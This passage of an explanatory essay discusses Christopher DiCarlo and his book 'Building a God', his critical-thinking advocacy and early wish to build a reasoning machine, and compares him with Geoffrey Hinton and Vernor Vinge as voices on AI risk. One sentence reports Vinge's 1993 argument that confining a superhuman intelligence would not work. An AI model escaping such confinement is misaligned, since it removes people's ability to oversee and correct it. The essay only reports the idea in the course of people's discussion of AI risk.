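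DiCarlo still promotes critical thinking, his old subject. He told Jacobsen he would keep lobbying governments to put it into schools, and a chapter of *Building a God* teaches it to readers so that they can judge AI for themselves. Publishers Weekly thought the book nearly lost sight of AI here as it explained what an argument is and the philosophy of Thomas Hobbes. DiCarlo connects the two subjects because he expects pressure for regulation to come from voters, who first have to understand the argument.

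### A would-be builder who warns

Jacobsen first asked DiCarlo why he had written *Building a God*, and DiCarlo's answer included the OSTOK Project. He is hard to dismiss as someone who simply dislikes technology, because he wanted this machine before most people had heard of the idea and still hopes that AI will transform medicine. The story also gives him something of his own to say, which is useful because Publishers Weekly described his book as "a collection of other authors' thoughts".

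DiCarlo doesn't depend on the project, though. The published summaries of his interviews with WBUR, Joel and The Good Question Podcast don't mention it, and an early publisher's description of the book introduces him as "a global leader in the ethics of artificial intelligence".

Geoffrey Hinton is the better-known example of an AI builder who warns about the technology's risks. The University of Manitoba (2026), which hosted a lecture by him, credits him with the foundational discoveries behind today's AI, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton can be wrong about the future, but he knows from long experience how these systems learn and how their abilities have surprised the people who made them. DiCarlo's story is good evidence that a well-meaning person can want a reasoning machine very much, but because he never built one, it is almost no evidence of how such a machine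 would behave.

The worry was not unusual for its time either. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and argued that confining it would not work. Anyone who read him in the 1990s could have had DiCarlo's fears without proposing a machine. DiCarlo may well have reached them by himself, but an early worry can be mistaken, and this one concerned a computer that nobody had designed. Whether today's systems are dangerous depends on how they behave in tests and in use. Thinking about the problem early also did not help him predict when it would arrive. By his own account, until ChatGPT came out he thought it was at least another 40 years away.
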